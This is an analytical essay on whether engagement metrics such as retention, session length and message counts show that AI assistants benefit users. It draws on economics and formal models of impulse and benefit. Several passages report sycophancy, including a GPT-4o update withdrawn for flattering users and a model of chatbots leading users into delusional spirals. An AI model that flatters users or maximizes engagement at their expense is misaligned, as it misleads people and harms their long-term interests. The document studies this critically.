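# When engagement metrics track the helpfulness of AI assistants

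## What engagement metrics record and what they are used to show

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product, such as how often they come back, how long they stay or how many messages they send. Companies that build AI assistants (programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language) routinely collect these figures and often treat them as a sign of how good the assistant is. OpenAI explained how it interprets them for ChatGPT in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It cares less about time spent and clicks, and considers less time in the product to be often a sign that it worked. It also expects people whom ChatGPT really helps to want more from it and subscribe "for the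 long haul".

A server log records only visits, so any claim that the visitor is better off is an inference. The inference seems sensible, since someone who gets an answer in two minutes and comes back next week with a new question has probably done better than someone who needed an hour for the same answer. How safe it is depends on what the metric counts and what else could have affected the metric.

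OpenAI has continued to distinguish between whether people return to ChatGPT and how long they stay. In January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements, which usually earn a company more the longer people stay. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company does not optimize for time spent. Two months later, in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that there is no single thing to optimize for and that the real measure is whether people achieve their goals. When the interviewer then asked him to divide 100 points among the company's metrics, he put them all on long-term retention. If enough people come back after three months, he said, "you're really solving their problems".

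### What each measure counts

Retention is the share of users still active after a set period, such as 7 or 30 days. It depends on how "active" is defined and which period is chosen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active in its weekly figures if they sent at least one message in the seven days before the start of the month, so someone who asked for a single recipe counts the same as someone who talked to ChatGPT every evening. Turley's interviewer showed retention curves that "smile", meaning they dip as people stop using the product and rise again when some of them return months later. Turley attributed this to people needing months to discover what they can hand over to an assistant. A 7-day figure would miss the later rise. He also recalled that when ChatGPT was mostly a tool for work, use fell at weekends and in the summer, so a return rate can also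 depend on when it is measured.

Session length is the time a person spends in one sitting, and it is the hardest of these measures to read. A long session may mean a difficult problem, an enjoyable conversation, or an assistant that got the answer wrong four times. Companies themselves change which direction they treat as good. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company reported that teenagers average less than a quarter of an hour a day and that under 2% of them go past three hours at a stretch. Technology companies were then facing scrutiny over the risks of chatbots, and in that setting the low number is the reassuring one. (It is an average, of course, and 2% of a very large group is still a lot of teenagers.)

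Message counts have a similar problem, because they rise both when a person brings more work to the assistant and when a person has to repeat a request. OpenAI's depth measure compares the number of messages a user sent in the latest 28 days with the number sent in the first 28 days after opening the account. A companion measure, breadth, compares how many of 53 kinds of task the user has tried. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The rise in breadth is the more interesting result because repeating requests would not produce it.

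Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* took a random sample of 45,000 users of Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft assistant, and classified them by their weekly chat sessions in May 2024 as light (one), medium (two or three) or heavy (four or more). The heavy users did more professional and complex work. Idle chatter is therefore a less likely explanation for their high session counts, though this doesn't show how well the work turned out.

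Minutes and messages record less about use when the assistant is an agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself. A person may type one instruction, leave, and collect the result in the evening. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues therefore counted how many agents each person runs at once and how many output tokens, the small units of text a model writes, each person generates. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. By June 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was generating over 50 times as many output tokens as in November 2025. This doesn't show that the benefit grew 50 times, because tokens measure volume and some of the text may never have been opened.

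Other measures come closer to recording the user's own judgment. Explicit feedback is a reaction the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. It covers only the people who bother to click, and it records what they thought when they read the answer, before they acted on it. Where an assistant suggests code or the rest of a sentence, developers can track acceptance, the share of suggestions that the user keeps. Accepting a suggestion is a real decision, but the user may delete the accepted text an hour later. Stated intention to return is the answer to a survey question such as "Would you use this again?" It suits studies too short to observe whether people return, but it is a prediction people make about their own behavior. Paid renewal has the advantage that it costs the user money, but many subscriptions renew automatically, and the person who pays for a business account is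 often not the person who uses it.

Some companies have tried to measure quality more directly. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI division, told Dastin (2025), in *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, that the division tracks daily and weekly users but focuses on the rate of successful sessions. An AI model reads anonymized chat logs and helps judge which sessions went well. Suleyman described time spent as a crude proxy for quality from an era when software companies got less feedback. The success rate is probably an improvement, though the logs contain only what users revealed before they left. Suleyman said the rate had risen dramatically in four months but declined to disclose it.

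### Three claims a rising metric may support

When an engagement metric rises, people may conclude that users will keep using the assistant, that users benefit from it, or that the assistant has a good character. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Usage data bear directly on the modest claim, which is about continued use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, mostly limits itself to that claim. Business users sent about three times as many requests to the company's large reasoning models as they had seven months earlier. The report compared this growth with the models' gains on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Across 19 kinds of department the correlation between the two was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), and the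 report concluded that benchmarks may help to forecast usage. A correlation of that size leaves almost nine tenths of the variation between departments unexplained, and with only 19 departments it could fairly easily arise by chance. Growth in use is therefore a loose guide to growth in ability, even here, where the work is professional and the models clearly improved.

The claim that an assistant benefits its users is a bigger one. An assistant is helpful to the extent that it advances what the user would want on reflection, including after the conversation ends. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of the values it wants its assistant Claude to have, takes a similar view and distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user. It asks Claude to attend to what a person wants right now, the goals behind the request, and the person's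 long-term wellbeing. It does not treat heavy reliance as a fault in itself, since someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it and would endorse relying on Claude for it. But it rejects compulsive engagement and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good. Usage logs record a return visit the same way whether the user came back out of compulsion or for good reasons.

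Companies do present evidence of use as evidence of benefit. The June 2026 figures on messages and tasks measure only use, yet OpenAI introduced them as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". That may well be true, but counts of messages and active users cannot establish it.

An assistant's character is its set of stable dispositions, such as honesty, readiness to disagree and care for the user's lasting interests. The failing that matters most for engagement is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user without good reason. Anthropic describes it as agreeing too much instead of challenging the user, which may be what a person wants to hear but may still harm their wellbeing in the long run. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions among its forms.

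Suppose a woman looking for work shows her application letters to an assistant that praises every letter it sees. She enjoys the praise and comes back each week. If the letters are bad, she gets nothing from the assistant except more rejections. If the letters are good and she only lacked the nerve to send them, the praise leads her to send them and she finds a job. She has benefited, and would say so. But the assistant would have praised a hopeless letter just as warmly, so its character is no better than in the first case, and she was lucky that her letters were good. An assistant's character concerns what it would do in conversations that have not happened yet, which a usage record does not cover.

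### How the figures enter a launch decision

Developers mostly see these metrics in A/B tests, experiments that randomly give users different versions of a product and compare how the users behave. Because assignment is random, if the group with the new version returns more often, by a margin too large for luck, the new version caused the difference. Without random assignment, a rise in return visits might come from a news story or the start of the school year. However, the test does not show why the new version brought people back.

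OpenAI runs A/B tests late in its release process. According to its May 2025 description, a candidate model first goes through offline evaluations on fixed sets of test questions, then hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judge how it feels to use, and safety checks. OpenAI then gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. In April 2025 it launched a GPT-4o update based on such signals, despite the doubts of some expert testers, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good, and to adding an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases so that interested users can give direct feedback earlier.

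*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT in early 2023, when some colleagues asked Turley why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. That October, a memo to staff set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Once managers commit to raising a metric, it comes under a different kind of pressure than when they only monitored it.

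The other difficulty is that a limited pilot supplies only days or weeks of data. A company that decides after two weeks cannot know its 30-day retention, let alone whether people will be back in three months, which is the test Turley prefers. It has to use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a slower outcome. OpenAI did this in its trial of ads in ChatGPT. In March 2026, less than ten weeks after the company announced the plan, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported that measures of consumer trust had not moved and that users seldom dismissed the ads, and it cited these signals as support for expanding the pilot. Users may have welcomed the ads, but they may also have learned to scroll past them, and trust may decline too slowly for a pilot to detect.

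### When a metric is evidence of good character

Judging whether a rising metric supports the claim that an assistant is good requires comparing how often a good assistant and a bad one would produce the rise. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. A good assistant usually would produce the rise, but it is easy to forget to ask how often a bad one would. A metric is evidence of good character only if a candid assistant would produce it more often than a flattering one.

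In an invented example, 60 out of 100 candid new versions would raise two-week retention in an A/B test, and 30 out of 100 flattering ones would. The ratio is 2, so a rise doubles the odds that the version is candid, and a developer who thought the two equally likely should now think candor twice as likely as flattery. If 60 of the flattering versions would raise retention instead of 30, the ratio is 1 and a rise is no evidence either way. If 90 would, the ratio is two thirds, and a rise should make the developer more suspicious that the version is flattering.

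If both kinds of assistant raise retention equally often, the ratio is 1, and adding users to the test does not change that. A larger sample gives a more exact estimate of how much retention rose, but the estimate does not help the developer tell them apart. To do that, the developer needs a measure on which the two kinds score differently.

The ratio also depends on the alternative being considered. People tend to abandon a tool that does not work, so high retention may be quite good evidence that an assistant is competent rather than useless, but it may be weak evidence that the assistant is candid rather than flattering, because people have reasons to return to both. Turley's remark about three months compares people whose problems ChatGPT solves with people who gradually stop using it. To draw a conclusion about character, one would also need to know how many people come back after three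 months to an assistant that mostly tells them they are right.

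## The case that users return to what helps them

The obvious reply is that few people would keep coming back to an assistant that only told them they were right. They would notice that their code still did not run, or that they were still losing the argument with their landlord, and go elsewhere. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference: the inference from what people choose to what they prefer. Applied to assistants, it runs roughly like this:

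1. Users know what they are trying to achieve better than the company or any outside observer does.
2. They try the assistant many times on their own tasks, so they learn how well it serves those aims.
3. They can leave cheaply, for a rival assistant, a search engine, a knowledgeable friend or their own effort.
4. People in that position mostly abandon a product that does not serve them.
5. These users keep coming back.

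Conclusion: the assistant probably serves their aims better than the alternatives they know of.

The argument that users return to what helps them is a good one. Users decide whether to return based on things only they know, such as why they asked and what happened afterwards, so the company doesn't need a theory of what is good for people. Returning also takes time, which makes it better evidence than ticking "very satisfied" on a survey. And anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain how hundreds of millions of adults keep making the same mistake. The conclusion is modest, though, because an assistant can be better than the alternatives and still be mediocre.

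### What a choice reveals

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), for a narrower purpose. He wanted a theory of demand that did not rely on utility, which nobody could observe. If a shopper buys basket x at prices p when a different basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), the shopper has revealed a preference for x over y. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom, is that the same shopper never reveals the opposite preference. If they buy y at some other prices p′, then x must have cost more than y (p′·x > p′·y). This tests whether choices are consistent. Someone who opens the same assistant every evening passes the test, as does a chain smoker, so passing does not show that a choice was good for the person who made it. People often assume that it does without noticing.

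Amartya Sen objected that observers cannot even judge consistency from choices alone. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. These choices look inconsistent unless the observer knows that the guest thinks it rude to take the last apple. Sen had argued earlier in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people also act from commitment, doing what they think they ought to do even when something else would leave them better off. An employee who uses the company's assistant out of loyalty to the team may be an example.

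Daniel Hausman's criticism, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), matters most for assistants. People choose based on what they want and what they believe, so an observer who sees only the choice can't work out either one without knowing the other. Suppose a man asks an assistant about his tax return every spring because he wants correct answers and believes he is getting them. He comes back even if that belief is wrong. His visits show that he prefers correct tax advice to none, but unless his belief is true, they don't show that the assistant gives it. Hausman does accept preferences as evidence about welfare when people are pursuing their own good and are competent judges of it. Retention could meet that standard, but someone would have to check that users satisfy both conditions.

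Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to preserve as much of the approach as they could. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe a choice by the available options plus "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the default setting, which may affect the choice without changing what the options are worth. One option counts as better than another only if people never pick the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If choices change with the conditions, the options can't be ranked unless independent evidence shows that some of the choices were mistakes. Their example of a mistake is an American in London who looks left and unintentionally steps in front of a car coming from the right.

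What a choice reveals about a person's preferences depends on their beliefs, options and self-control. Returning to an assistant therefore shows that it helps users only if they have real alternatives, can switch easily, are not acting on impulse, bear the consequences of a bad answer, and can tell a bad answer from a good one.

### Whether users have somewhere else to go

Many users of AI assistants already use alternatives. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users of generative AI in March 2026 and found that they used 2.6 products on average, with a median of two. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months. They recruited mostly through technology forums, and four fifths of their respondents used AI daily, so typical users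 are probably less likely to have used more than one.

People also stop paying for products they don't want. In credit card data from Earnest Analytics' *AI Series Part 3*, 74% of paying ChatGPT customers were still paying after three quarters, compared with 20–40% for most AI tools. If habit alone kept people subscribed, we would expect the other tools to keep their customers too.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which followed 2,439 Americans whose e-mail receipts showed subscriptions to both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. Six months later, about a quarter of them paid only for Claude and 5% paid only for ChatGPT. They could try both products on their own tasks before choosing which to keep, roughly as the argument assumes. But they are unusual, since the same panel had almost 41,000 people who paid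 for ChatGPT and not for Claude. The receipts also don't show why anyone cancelled.

People sometimes use a second assistant without comparing it with the first. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) measured how much time users spent in an app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. In every pairing but one, they spent more time in the original app after the download. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. Trying a rival may have confirmed that the first app was better, or people may download a second assistant when they have a lot of work to do, and use both more.

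Many users have little choice of assistant, because employers pick one for their staff and phone makers pick one for their customers. In a survey of people who use an assistant built into their phone, PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* found ChatGPT and Google Gemini tied at 40%, with the old Google Assistant at 37%. It attributed Google Assistant's continued reach to years of default placement on Android phones. People also leave assistants for reasons unrelated to answer quality. According to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped after a deal with the US Department of War.

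Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible because a user can open another browser tab. That is true for someone with a one-off question, but less so for someone whose assistant has a year of saved conversations about their business, their health and how they like their e-mails written. In the same survey, 12% of the requests for new features were for long-term memory across conversations, which would make assistants more useful but also harder to leave.

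Habit also works against premise 2, that users keep testing the assistant. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The overall pattern of use changed a good deal, but mostly because new users arrived with different habits. Individuals changed very little, and the variety of purposes and subjects for which each person used the assistant fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their active days. These users seem to have decided early what the assistant was for and then stopped exploring.

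Even a user who switches freely can only choose among the assistants on offer. If one of them invents court cases and the others don't, people can leave it for the others. But if all of them flatter, none loses users to a rival that doesn't, even if they compete hard on speed and price.

### Impulse and consequences

If someone opens an assistant on impulse and regrets it afterwards, the visit is poor evidence of what they want on reflection. Impulse probably matters little for someone fixing a spreadsheet at work and more for someone chatting in bed at 1 a.m.

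Bad answers also have to harm the users themselves, because otherwise users have no reason to leave. A manager who saves an afternoon by having an assistant write a long report will use it again, even though colleagues have to spend that much time finding the errors. Somebody who gets help writing a cruel message to a former partner may be very satisfied with it, even though it hurts the recipient. Sometimes a bad answer does harm the user, but so much later that they don't connect the harm with the assistant, as when a student who has handed in generated essays all year has to write one in an exam.

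### Whether users can judge the answer

Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), classified goods by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search good before paying, as with the style of a dress, but they have to try an experience good, such as a brand of canned tuna. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which have qualities that buyers cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary. Repeat custom is therefore good evidence of quality only when buyers can readily judge what they bought.

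Assistants supply all three kinds of good. A user can judge a generated picture or a birthday rhyme before using it, so these are close to search goods. Recipes, spreadsheet formulas and most code are experience goods, since the user judges them by trying them (although code that runs can still have a security hole). A job application letter is also an experience good in principle, but the feedback is slow and noisy, because an applicant can learn almost nothing about the letter from a single rejection.

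Summaries are harder to judge. The user could check one by reading the whole document, but they asked for a summary to avoid doing that. Darby and Karni's definition depends on how hard it is to judge quality, so a summary that would take three hours to check is close to a credence good. Many factual questions are similar on a smaller scale, because people could check the answers but don't bother.

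Medical and legal advice are the clearest credence cases. Most coughs go away within a few weeks, so a person who follows an assistant's advice about a cough will usually get better, whether the advice was good or useless. A contract clause may look fine for years because no dispute tests it. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until after the user has died, so the user may never learn of the mistake. In all of these cases users judge the answer by whether it was clear, confident and kind, because they can see those qualities, and a return visit shows that the assistant is good at providing them.

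By checking the answers they can, users learn to some extent how far to trust the assistant on the ones they can't. But forty good recipes are weak evidence that the assistant's advice about combining two medicines is right. Asking a second assistant helps more. If the two disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because models train on much of the same text and can make the same mistake.

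It is hard to say how much use falls into each category. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), used software to classify more than a million conversations from consumer accounts. According to United Nations University's summary of the results, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, programming made up only 4.2% of messages in mid-2025. Practical guidance accounted for about 29%, and information seeking and writing for about 24% each. Those three groups mix things users can easily check, such as how to descale a kettle, with things they can't, so the figures don't show the share of each. They do show that consumers make relatively few requests of the kind the argument fits best, such as for code that runs or fails in front of the user.

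In the same summary, self-expression had the best ratio of good to bad interactions, while technical help and multimedia had the worst. Technical requests may be harder, but we would also expect this result if users are more easily dissatisfied when they can see the failure. Complaints seem to follow a similar pattern. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 38 of 170 comments about frustrations concerned made-up facts and only five concerned sycophancy. Sycophancy may be rarer, or people may find it harder to notice when they are the ones being praised.

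### Use over time

The best usage data in favor of the argument come from sign-up cohorts, groups of people who opened their accounts in the same period. If ChatGPT were a novelty, each cohort's use should fade. Chatterji and colleagues found that use had grown within every cohort up to July 2025, and that earlier cohorts consistently used it more than later ones. They attribute the growth to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do. Both explanations imply that users benefit, but growing habit would produce the same pattern.

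The kind of use changed too. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. David Deming, who co-wrote the paper, said in his newsletter, forklightning, that over two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within cohorts rather than new kinds of people signing up. This is good evidence that people choose to use ChatGPT for more parts of their lives. But use grew fastest outside work, where there is usually no colleague or client to catch a bad answer.

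An average can also rise because people leave. Suppose that in a cohort of ten users, five send 2 messages a day and five send 10, for an average of 6. If the five light users quit, the average among those who remain is 10, although nobody has increased their use. A cohort average avoids this only if it counts the people who quit as zeros. The same problem may affect OpenAI's finding that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

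OpenAI also found that users have tried twice as many kinds of task by then, but this count is cumulative, so it cannot fall even if a person later uses the assistant for only one kind of task. Hicke and Tomlinson counted the purposes active in each period separately, which may partly explain why they found that users' purposes narrowed. They also studied a different product in an earlier year, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

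Hicke and Tomlinson's data also offer the argument some support. People who went on to use Copilot heavily completed more of their tasks from early on, as we would expect if people stayed because the assistant worked for them. But the measure of completion is weak. An AI model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who judged a sample by hand agreed on only 62% of it. In many of the "incomplete" conversations the researchers checked in a second, public dataset, the user had no real task and had typed something like "Hi". The heavy users may just have been clearer about what they wanted.

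### What users would need to be paid to stop

Most people pay nothing for AI assistants, so the price does not show how much users value them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead estimated willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. They asked each respondent whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the share of users who would refuse each amount. The median valuation is the amount that half would refuse, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

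The mean monthly value per user rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the March figure by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives an annual benefit to American consumers of about $172 billion. The latest update, on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the annual benefit at $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came entirely from user growth, and the average value per user fell slightly.

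The median is far lower than the mean. In March 2026, half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11, up from roughly $3 the year before (the paper gives both $3.39 and $2.27 for 2025). The mean is high because a minority of users value assistants very highly. About 12% refused even $500, and that group accounts for some $60 of the $124.50 mean. These amounts are also less reliable than results from a trial that pays people to stop, because nobody actually had to give up their assistant.

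The amounts may also reflect dependence, which raises the payment a person would demand just as benefit does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they do not account for "digital addiction" or for lost expertise. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, which fits either explanation. How people used the tools is more informative. With other differences held constant, people who used AI to find information were about 7 percentage points less likely to accept the money than those who did not. The gap was about 6 points for technical help and about 4 for self-expression, which includes chitchat and role play, though the last estimate is less certain. If attachment were the main reason people valued assistants, self-expression should have shown the largest gap.

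## A model of when more use means more benefit

People may stay in a conversation because it is useful or because they find it hard to stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how the two combine. They had social media and video feeds in mind, but much of the model also applies to assistants. They compare the company behind a feed to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, assuming the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Like the host, the company in the model wants to benefit its users but can observe only how much they consume, so the problem would remain even if nobody were trying to make money.

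### The two phases of a session

The model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the latest item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. In a feed the items are posts or videos. With an assistant, each item can be one exchange, meaning a message and its reply. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that self is still interested.
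- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise have done in the time one item takes.

In the first phase the reflective self is interested. The user always takes a first item, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q). Each item gives the user value v and uses time worth W elsewhere, so the phase is worth (v−W)/(1−q) on average.

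The second phase starts when the reflective self has had enough. If the last item did not trigger the impulsive self, the user leaves at once. Otherwise the user takes another item, with probability p, and then another, with probability p². The expected number of these extra items is p + p² + … = p/(1−p). They are worth nothing to the reflective self but still cost W each, so the user loses pW/(1−p). Adding the two phases gives:

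Expected benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self never opens the app, so session length and benefit are both zero. Otherwise, the unwanted phase makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. If p is zero, there is no unwanted phase, and a rise in q makes sessions longer and more beneficial. People who treat long sessions as a good sign have this case in mind.

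### Three ways to double a session

Suppose W = 1 and an assistant starts with v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0. Sessions last five exchanges on average and are worth 5 to the user. The company tries three new versions, and each doubles the average session length.

| Version | v | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
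| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Slower | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The moreish version gives the user five exchanges that each gain 1 and then five that each lose 1. The slower version involves no impulse. It delivers the same total value as the original, 10, but takes ten exchanges, and the extra time cancels the gain. An A/B test that measured average session length would score all three versions the same.

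Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the version with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available version, it must be either more moreish or slower, meaning that it holds their interest for longer with less value per item. Their example of slowness is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

They also work out what happens when a company raises only moreishness. In the example, p = 1/2 gives a length of 6 and a benefit of 4, and p = 3/4 gives a length of 8 and a benefit of 2. At p = 5/6 the length reaches 10 and the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user quits, which they call going "cold turkey". The general proof is that as long as the benefit is above zero, the user still comes and a little more moreishness makes the session longer, so use cannot peak while the user is still gaining anything. A company that tracks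 session length would see it rise with each increase in moreishness until it suddenly collapsed.

Moreishness is not necessarily bad, because the same trait may also make an item more valuable. Suppose a warmer tone raises both moreishness and value, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 1/2, before falling to zero near p = 0.9. The company should stop at p = 1/2, but it can't identify that point from session length, which rises the whole way, to almost 14 exchanges.

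Session length is a safe target if no version is very moreish and all versions have about the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give a bound for the possible loss. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies within 0.05 of 2, and sessions with the best version last ten exchanges. Choosing the version with the longest sessions then reduces the user's benefit by at most about 1.1, out of roughly 10. Almost all of that loss comes from the small differences in value. This bound supports using the metric, but a company would already have to know that its versions are about equally good per exchange, which is usually what it ran the test to find out.

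### What the decision to come back adds

In this model, the impulsive self controls only whether a session continues. The reflective self decides whether to start one after weighing the whole session, including the part it expects to regret. A visit, unlike session length alone, therefore shows that the user expects to gain at least as much from the session as from doing something else.

Counting visits can also reveal a change that isn't visible from session length alone. Suppose the value of people's outside time is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an assistant has v = 2 and q = 0.8. If p = 0, everyone visits and has five exchanges. If p rises to 5/6, people whose time is worth more than 1 stop visiting, and the rest have ten exchanges each. The average session length doubles, the number of visits halves, and the total number of exchanges stays the same. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing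 these measures for this reason.

All of this relies on users correctly predicting the overall value of a visit, though they don't need to know p, q and v separately. If p = 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, a session lasts 14 exchanges and leaves the user 4 worse off. A user who forgets about the impulsive self expects to gain 5, and comes back every evening.

People may eventually notice that they always stay too long, but they are less likely to notice that the assistant has misled them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but wrongly believes that a sycophantic chatbot is impartial. Even this user can spiral into a false belief, and would then also overestimate the value of the next visit.

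Temptation may affect the decision to visit too. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models people as choosing between the items on offer and an outside option by a weighted mix of "enrichment", an option's lasting value, and "temptation", its immediate appeal. Suppose the two have equal weight, and an evening with an assistant scores 2 for enrichment and 8 for temptation, while calling a friend scores 6 and 2. The person chooses the assistant, which averages 5 to the call's 4, although the call would have done them three times as much good. If people decide to open assistants this way, a return visit doesn't show a benefit, even when they know exactly what they will get.

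Even if the reflective self predicts the benefit correctly, its visits show only that the expected benefit is above zero. A user who gains 10 from each session and a user who gains 0.01 both come back. If p were slightly lower in the moreish version in the table, a user with W = 1 would visit it as often as the version that is useful for longer, and the sessions would be the same length. Retention would therefore help a company avoid versions that leave this user worse off than having no assistant, but it wouldn't help the company pick the good version over the nearly useless one.

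Users could in principle demand more by staying away until the assistant improves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to systems that adapt to their users, with chatbots among its examples. An engineer may want a quick answer from a chatbot that earns more from long conversations. A therapy chatbot may keep people talking by affirming what they feel while delaying their progress. Users can refuse these tempting conversations, but they have to give up some tolerable sessions before the system adapts.

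When the system's other users are mostly happy with the tempting mode, refusing it benefits only a user who plans far enough ahead. If the better mode is worth b per session and the tempting one a, the user has to plan over more than b/(b−a) sessions. This threshold is two sessions when b = 10 and a = 5, but ten when a = 9. An easy-to-use "not interested" button would lower it from ten to about five and a half if tempting sessions last twice as long. So users may rationally keep returning to a mode they like less, particularly when it is only slightly worse.

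### Telling benefit from impulse by the timing of returns

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that a user in Kleinberg's model either visits or doesn't, whereas real users come more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. They propose using the timing of visits to separate benefit from impulse. Each session makes another visit more likely for a while, and they assume that the pull of a moreish session fades quickly while the pull of a useful one lasts. The rate of visits at any moment is a base rate μ plus, for every past session,

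α₁β₁e^(−β₁Δ) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂Δ)

where Δ is the time since that session. The first term is impulse and the second is benefit. Each α is the average number of further visits that the session triggers directly, and each β is the speed at which the pull fades. In their main simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive pull has dropped to about 2% of its starting strength and the useful pull to 37%. A burst of visits soon after a session would point to impulse, and a raised rate long afterwards would point to benefit.

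Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data on visit times and the content of each session, a statistician can recover the benefit and impulse terms, provided that their effects fade at different speeds. In their simulations, the estimates became very poor when the speeds were equal. Choosing content by estimated benefit gave users the highest benefit possible in the simulation. Choosing it by benefit and impulse together gave them much less benefit, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

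The method needs a lot of data. The simulation that varied the fading speeds used about a million sessions from a single user. Someone who opened an assistant ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. They generated the simulated data from their own model, so the simulations test the estimation method and not the assumption that impulse fades faster.

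That assumption is the weak point for assistants. Agarwal and colleagues leave out long-term addiction, where people come back whatever their last session was like. If people can keep wanting an assistant after they stop liking it, the slow term will include some of that wanting. The proof also requires that the content of a session does not depend on when the user came before, which is false of an assistant that remembers last week's conversation. People also often come back only because they have a new problem, such as next year's taxes, and this can look like a slow pull even if the last answer wasn't useful.

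Return visits can be a sign of harm when they come from habit. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who form habits and a feed that learns to maximize engagement. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly became addicted and stayed, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually stopped using the feed and did better. In such a population, high retention would be a bad sign, but the simulation assumes that prolonged use is harmful, so it shows only that this result is possible.

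### The parameters as traits of an assistant

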